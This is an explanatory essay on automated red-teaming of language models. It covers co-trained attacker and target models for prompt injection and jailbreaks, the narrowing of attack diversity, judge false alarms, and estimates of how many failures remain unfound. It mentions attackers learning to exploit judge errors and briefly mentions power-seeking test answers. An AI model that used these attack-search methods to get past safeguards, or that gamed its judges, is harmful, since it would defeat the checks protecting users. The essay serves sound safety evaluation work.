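OpenAI trained GPT-Red, its automated attacker for prompt injection, against targets that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure. The targets earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so they couldn't succeed by doing nothing. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for some of its largest post-training runs.

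OpenAI says that as the targets improved, its attacker, GPT-Red, was "forced to discover stronger and more diverse attacks". GPT-Red's 84% success rate, compared with 13% for human testers, supports the claim that the attacks were stronger, but the announcement includes no measure of diversity and no comparison with an attacker trained against fixed targets.

An early version of GPT-Red found a new class of direct prompt injection that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. This shows that the attacker can find unfamiliar attacks, but one new class is little evidence of how widely it searches.

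### Co-training that still narrowed

Bullwinkel and colleagues' report of narrowing led to Tava's experiments. They had trained the attacker and target as separate models with GRPO, switching between them every ten steps for up to 500 steps. Half of the target's training requests were harmless, and the target earned a reward for answering those helpfully.

Their diversity scores come from attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, so they don't measure how quickly or how much variety fell during co-training. There are indirect signs that it did fall. The researchers stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because continuing risked overfitting the target to a narrow set of attacks. The best co-trained target also improved unevenly. Attack success fell from 23.7% to 1.7% on one safety benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Bullwinkel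 and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrowness may explain the weaker result.

The attacker had probably narrowed its range of attacks before co-training began, because it had already trained against a fixed target. The changing target would then have had to reverse that narrowing as well as prevent more. The researchers trained the attacker first because the target quickly dominated when both models started from scratch, as deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Skipping the attacker's early training raised the average attack success rate on all four safety benchmarks, although the results varied widely between runs.

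Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, also used GRPO but added an explicit penalty for repetition. They trained the attacker, target and judge in turn, and included other models as additional targets. The penalty compares each new attack with a pool of earlier successes. If $s$ is the similarity, it has the form

$$e^{ks} - 1, \qquad k = \log\frac{11}{6}.$$

The published formula has the opposite sign, which would reward repetition, but the text makes clear that repetition is meant to be penalized. The penalty is 0.35 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 1, so it is disproportionately larger for close copies.

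Over 3,200 training steps, the largest attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68%, and Tan and colleagues report that its attacks remained highly diverse. This suggests that GRPO and co-training don't have to produce a narrow attacker. But the penalty and the additional targets could each have kept the attacks varied, so the result doesn't show what the changing target contributed.

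### Why the results differ

These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they compare different things.

| Study | Where the attacker starts | Comparison | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Active Attacks* | Original weights, restored after each repair | GFlowNet attacker with a fixed target | Higher across harm categories |
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary instruction-following model | Attacker with a fixed target | 17.8% higher |
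| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Attacker already trained on a fixed target | Earlier in training | Lower, but not measured during co-training |
| Tava | Ordinary instruction-following model | Its own starting point, and a fixed target | Lower than at the start, and close to the fixed-target result |

The choice of baseline could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose an attacker's diversity starts at 1.00 and falls to 0.50 against a fixed target but only to 0.59 against a changing one. Diversity is then 18% higher with the changing target than with the fixed one, but the attacker has still lost 41% of its original diversity.

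The attackers also differed in how freely they could choose a subject. In *Active Attacks*, the attacker could choose any subject, so repairing the target's privacy failures could push the attacker towards hate speech. The other attackers in the table were given a request to rewrite and were rewarded less if they strayed from it. They could look for a new tactic but not a new subject, so a score based on harm categories would mostly reflect the requests they were given.

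A short training run could also easily miss a later decline in diversity. In Tava's experiment, a changing target only delayed the narrowing, which was much clearer after 24 updates than after 12. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, and Bullwinkel and colleagues continued for up to 500. Steps differ in size between experiments, so these counts can't be compared directly.

The strength of the repairs is another likely difference. In the earlier example with three families of attack, which succeed 60%, 50% and 50% of the time, the best policy at $\beta = 0.05$ uses the leading family for 79% of its output. A weak repair that lowers that family's success rate to 55% reduces its share to 58%, while a strong repair that lowers the rate to 40% reduces its share to 6%. A target that learns slowly may therefore leave the attacker's most-used method in place for a long time.

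Finally, an attacker can be narrow at any given moment and still cover many topics over time. It might ask only about bereavement until the airline fixes that failure, then only about luggage, then only about missed connections. Each version of the attacker would look collapsed if tested alone, but their combined attacks would cover three topics. *Active Attacks* benefits from this by training its final attacker on prompts from every round. Tava measured the attacker after each update, which would miss any variety that built up across updates. A tester who uses co-training should therefore save successful attacks throughout the run, since the final attacker may no longer write the earlier ones.

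## How many of the failures found are real, and how many remain unfound?

When failures are rare, most of the test cases a judge flags can be false alarms, even if the judge wrongly flags only 1% of harmless responses. Exploration can make this worse, because a search that rewards unusual high-scoring prompts also collects the judge's unusual mistakes. Estimating how many kinds of failure remain unfound is harder. Software testers have borrowed methods for this from ecology, but the estimates cover only the failures that one attacker can reach.

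### Polite replies that scored as toxic

Hong and colleagues reported that curiosity-driven training found 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model whose developers had measured a toxicity rate of 0%. The four examples in their main results don't look toxic. One prompt asks what a child can do for a parent, and the model politely replies that children can't provide any kind of support. Another asks about playing college football, and the model replies that college football isn't a real activity. The classifier used as the judge, which was trained to detect hate speech, gave these replies toxicity probabilities of 85% and 51%. It gave the other two examples, about becoming a doctor and about a Chinese cook, 94% and 88%.

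The replies do reveal a fault. The model was instructed to explain why whenever a question made no sense, and it seems to have given such explanations even for sensible questions. A developer would want to know about this fault, but it has little to do with toxicity.

The set-up generates 40,000 test cases, and the judge flagged the replies to 196 of them, or about 0.5%. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would produce about as many flags even if the model never wrote anything toxic. Someone would have to read all 196 replies to know how many are toxic.

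Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to write test cases, and none of the 100 they wrote drew a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers took this as a sign that automated red-teaming finds failures that people overlook. But if 0.5% of replies are flagged at random, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 replies will be flagged.

### When failures are rare, most flags are wrong

Three numbers determine how far to trust a flag. Let $\pi$ be the share of test cases that really cause a failure, $\eta$ the share of real failures that the judge flags, and $\phi$ the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. *Agentic Security* (2026), which deals with AI tools for security testing, uses Bayes' rule to give the share of flags that are real:

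$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta + (1-\pi)\phi}.$$

Suppose 100 of 100,000 test cases make the airline's bot invent a rule. A judge that catches 90% of real failures flags 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 99,900 responses, that adds 999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are real.

Catching every real failure would raise the precision only to 9%. To make half the flags real, the tester would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.09%.

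Repairing the target increases the share of flags that are false. If the airline fixes the bot so that only ten test cases in 100,000 cause a failure, the same judge correctly flags nine and wrongly flags 1,000. The measured success rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.01%, although the repair removed 90% of the failures. An attacker that trains against a repeatedly repaired target may therefore learn increasingly from the judge's mistakes.

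*Agentic Security* describes a test tool that reported many successful attacks, most of which turned out to be refusals that repeated the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that pattern-matching judges catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. At those rates, even if one attack in ten succeeds, only about a quarter of the flagged replies are real successes.

These calculations treat the judge's mistakes as random, but a trained attacker can learn to cause them, so the true precision may be even lower.

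### How often do judges make mistakes?

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight judges from published red-teaming papers on the same model outputs. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the outputs, all from one attack method on two Llama models, and counted 48 as real successes. The table shows four of the judges, and its last column applies each judge's error rates to a test in which one case in 1,000 causes a failure.

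| Judge | Successes caught (of 48) | False flags (of 992) | Precision | Precision at one failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 22% | 0.6% |
| Matching refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% | 4% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% | 9% |

All four judges would do about as badly as the hypothetical airline judge, or worse, when failures are that rare. A GPT-4o judge with written criteria matched the human labels best. Those labels come from one person, and some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. For example, two judges flagged an absurd fake news story for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

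Agreement rates can hide these problems. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the human labels on 95% of these outputs, more than OpenAI Moderation's 92%. *SIRAJ* reports that its judge agreed with people on 94% of 100 test cases for AI agents. That is encouraging, but how strongly it supports the accuracy of the judge's flags depends on how many of the 100 cases were failures.

The mistakes also cluster by subject. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 replies from Llama-3, and 32 of them appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes against the same model, and 14 of the 16 involved misinformation. An attacker trained with that classifier would get little reward for eliciting misinformation and might stop producing such attacks, so a judge's errors can also narrow the range of failures found.

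*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that the judge StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. The labellers rated only 1,437 of these, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs, but its counts and its description of the ratings both fit 22%.) They counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work, so a stricter definition would give a lower figure. The figure also depends on the mix of attacks and models, so it isn't a general error rate for StrongREJECT.

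The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these flagged outputs, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. They would do better on ordinary outputs, which include the obvious refusals that the first judge had already removed, but a second judge would have to sort the flagged ones.

### Second judges and human audits

If a second judge had the same error rates as the airline's first one and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real flags and only ten of the 999 false ones, raising precision from 8% to 89%. A second judge that was right about flagged outputs 57% of the time, roughly the rate *A Coin Flip for Safety* found, would raise precision only to 11%.

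Adding more judges may not help either, because for several requests in that study the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. A second judge is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. OpenAI Moderation, for instance, was given only the response to score, so a judge that is also given the request might catch some of its mistakes. Wan and colleagues suggest comparing results under more than one judge, which can at least show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge.

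It also helps to collect several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are real and the mistakes are independent, ten flags have a 92% chance of including at least one real failure. But ten rewordings of one prompt may all be flagged because of the same mistake, so this works better when the attacker generates varied prompts.

Human audits are slower but more dependable. If the airline draws 200 of its 1,089 flags at random and finds that 16 are real, the estimated precision is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%. The full set therefore probably contains between 54 and 137 real failures. Multiplying the reported success rate by the precision gives a corrected rate. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack can make up to 10,000 attempts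 at each request, so it has many chances to trigger a false flag.

When test cases are varied, it makes sense to audit each kind of failure separately, because all the flags for some kinds may be mistakes. Auditing only flagged responses also can't reveal failures that the judge missed. The airline's judge missed ten among almost 99,000 unflagged responses, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

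Testers could instead keep only requests that are easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, and the judges' average accuracy rose to 70%. But the test then leaves out the failures that are hardest to recognise.

### Coverage needs a total

Measuring coverage requires a total, but nobody knows how many kinds of failure exist. Testers can choose a total, create one or estimate it.

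| Measure | Total it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filled archive cells | Cells that the tester defined | Misses failures outside the grid |
| Categories of a taxonomy | Categories on an existing list | Several categories may share one fault |
| Recovered planted faults | Faults that the tester added | Natural faults may be harder to find |
| Estimated unseen kinds | Kinds this attacker could reach | Other people may reach different kinds |

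A judge's false flags can fill an archive. With 2,000 attempts spread evenly over a 100-cell grid, each cell gets 20. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, each cell has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, so about 18 cells would look filled even if the target never failed. With 20,000 attempts, about 87 would. Archives that keep the highest-scoring prompt in each cell will keep a false flag until another prompt scores higher.

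A taxonomy allows fairer comparisons if the attacker didn't train on it. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) labelled successful attacks using a separate list of 397 strategies. Because the attackers had different numbers of successes, it shuffled each attacker's successes 80 times and averaged the number of distinct strategies seen after each success, a method ecologists call *rarefaction*. At equal numbers of successes against three commercial models, the new attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as an earlier attacker trained only for success.

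The ten most common strategies accounted for 47% to 55% of uses against each model. About half of uses therefore involved less common strategies, which a short search would be more likely to miss.

### Planted faults

A tester can deliberately add a known number of faults and measure what share of them an attacker finds. The airline could train a copy of its bot to invent rules in 20 specific situations, such as when a passenger asks about a lost musical instrument. It would then run an attacker without giving it any information about these faults. If the attacker finds 14, it has found 70% of them.

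If the attacker also finds 35 natural kinds of failure, and natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the bot has about 35/0.7 = 50 natural kinds. But faults deliberately trained into a model may be easier to trigger than those that arise by accident, in which case 50 is too low.

Software testers have long done something similar by making small deliberate changes to a program, called *mutants*, and checking whether their tests detect them. Böhme (2018) warns in *STADS* that a set of tests can detect every mutant and still miss real errors. Recovering planted faults therefore works better for comparing two attackers than for showing that a target is safe.

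Testers can also look for missed failures by comparing the results of different searches. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) compared a search guided by a judge with one guided by the target's probabilities for how its response might continue. The two searches found partly different failures in the same models, so each missed some that the other found.

### Estimating the kinds that nobody has seen

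Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species in a forest. They can't catch every insect, but they can use the number of species they have caught only once to estimate how many they have missed. Böhme applied this idea to *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input is like an insect, and its species is a behavior it triggers in the program, such as the path the program takes through its code.

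Suppose the airline has confirmed 500 failures of 60 kinds. It has seen 25 of those kinds exactly once and ten exactly twice. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the codebreaker Alan Turing developed during the Second World War, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{25}{500} = 5\%.$$

Here $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the number of failures. This works because, if you set aside one of the 500 failures at random, there is a 5% chance that it is the only one of its kind and so would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 499.

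The *Chao1 estimate* gives the total number of kinds. If $S$ is the number found so far and $f_2$ is the number seen twice, then

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 60 + \frac{499}{500} \times \frac{25^2}{20} \approx 91.$$

Many kinds of failure seen once and few seen twice suggest that many others haven't appeared at all. If the airline had taken a larger sample and seen 50 kinds twice instead of ten, Chao1 would add only about six unseen kinds instead of 31. Chao1 is usually a lower bound, because the data may contain no sign of very rare kinds. It is accurate when the unseen kinds and those seen once are about equally rare.

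About 95% of the attacker's future failures should be of known kinds, but the airline has found at most about two-thirds of the kinds the attacker can reach. A related formula in Böhme's paper predicts that another 500 failures would reveal about 17 new kinds. Those 500 would double the original sample, and the usual advice is not to predict further ahead than that.

The 5% is also uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the Good–Turing estimate for a different purpose, gives a bound on its error:

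$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}, \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\gamma.$$

With 500 failures and 95% confidence, the worst-case error bound is 23 percentage points. It shrinks to 2.3 points with 50,000 failures. Böhme cites another result that puts the typical error for 500 failures below about 4.5 points, which is still almost as large as the estimate.

The judge's mistakes can distort both estimates, because an unusual output that it wrongly flags often looks like a new kind of failure. Suppose ten of the 25 kinds seen once are mistakes. Removing them leaves 490 failures of 50 kinds, 15 of them seen once. The estimated chance that the next failure is a new kind then falls from 5% to 3%, and the estimated total number of kinds falls from 91 to 61.

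Deciding what counts as one kind of failure causes similar trouble, because splitting a common kind into many narrow ones creates more kinds seen only once. Biologists have this problem too. In a study that Böhme cites, experts shown two pictures of bumblebees correctly judged whether the bees were the same species only 60% of the time.

No study on arXiv appears to have used Good–Turing or Chao1 to estimate how many kinds of failure remain unseen in a red-teamed language model. Song and colleagues borrowed rarefaction from ecology, but used it to compare strategies attackers had already used. The evidence for using either estimator in red-teaming therefore comes from other kinds of software.

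### The estimate belongs to one attacker

Böhme stresses that the estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. The Good–Turing estimate for an attacker that writes only in English could be close to zero even if the bot invents rules for every passenger who writes in Turkish.

The 5% doesn't apply to passengers either, because they ask questions in different proportions. An estimate for them would require a random sample of their questions.

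The formulas also assume that the chance of finding each kind stays roughly the same during the search. Fuzzers that learn from earlier results break this assumption. In a week-long test of an image-processing library reported by Böhme, the number of program paths found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after almost six hours. Then the fuzzer suddenly discovered many more, and by the end of the week it had found 5,392. The estimate of how much it had covered dropped steeply and took about 12 hours to recover.

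Böhme also ran ten 100-hour tests on each of six programs and found that the estimates became more accurate over time. He attributes this to the fact that this type of fuzzer changes its behaviour only when it discovers something, and discoveries become rarer. A trained attacker's behaviour may not stabilise in the same way, because every update can change what it writes.

These estimates are especially misleading when an attacker collapses onto one kind of failure, because they make the search look complete when the attacker has only stopped exploring. If the last 500 failures it found are all about bereavement fares, no kind appears only once, so Good–Turing gives a 0% chance that the next failure is a new kind, and Chao1 gives a total of one kind.

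A novelty reward can instead make the estimates too high, because it discourages the attacker from repeating itself and so more kinds of failure appear only once. Removing duplicates before counting has a similar effect, because the formulas use how often each kind came up.

The simplest solution is to stop training, draw many independent test cases from the fixed attacker, and apply the formulas to those. A tester who has saved several versions of the attacker can choose one at random for each test case, which gives an estimate for the whole collection. Neither estimate predicts what the attackers would find after more training.

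The same approach can also help when a search finds no failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of seeing any new behaviour is then an upper limit on the chance of a new error. For example, after a day of testing the image library, the fuzzer had run about 125 million inputs without a crash, and 95 paths had appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next input would cause a crash was therefore less than one in a million. Doing this for the airline's bot would mean sorting all its answers, including the correct ones, into kinds.

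### Forecasting a failure that someone has named

For a specific failure, Jones and colleagues can forecast how bad the worst query will be in a much larger set. They start with the probability $p$ that a query produces the failure, which can be above zero even if the target's first few answers are fine. They then convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, with the logarithm of the number of queries on the other axis. Extending the line gives the forecast. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest scores will often follow such a line.

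When the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same amount. Suppose the airline finds that one query in 100 makes the bot invent a luggage rule at least 0.01% of the time, and one in 1,000 does so at least 0.1% of the time. Then $-\log p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, and the forecast is that it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries.

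| How rare the query is | $-\log p$ | Chance that it causes the failure |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| One in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| One in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| One in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2% |
| One in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5% |

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

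The forecasts also worked for power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, although such answers may not reflect what a model would do in practice. The largest tests covered about three orders of magnitude, so forecasting from a thousand queries to the billions that a popular model handles would extrapolate well beyond the tested range.

Judge errors limit this method too. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, every query appears to fail at least 1% of the time, which hides the much smaller probabilities in the table. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the target's probability of writing one specific harmful sentence. This requires no judge, but it leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment, they sampled complete responses and searched for a keyword, which could also count refusals that contained it.

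The forecasts also assume that people don't adapt their queries to the model's responses, though a determined attacker would. And they require someone to specify the type of failure in advance, as with the categories of an archive.
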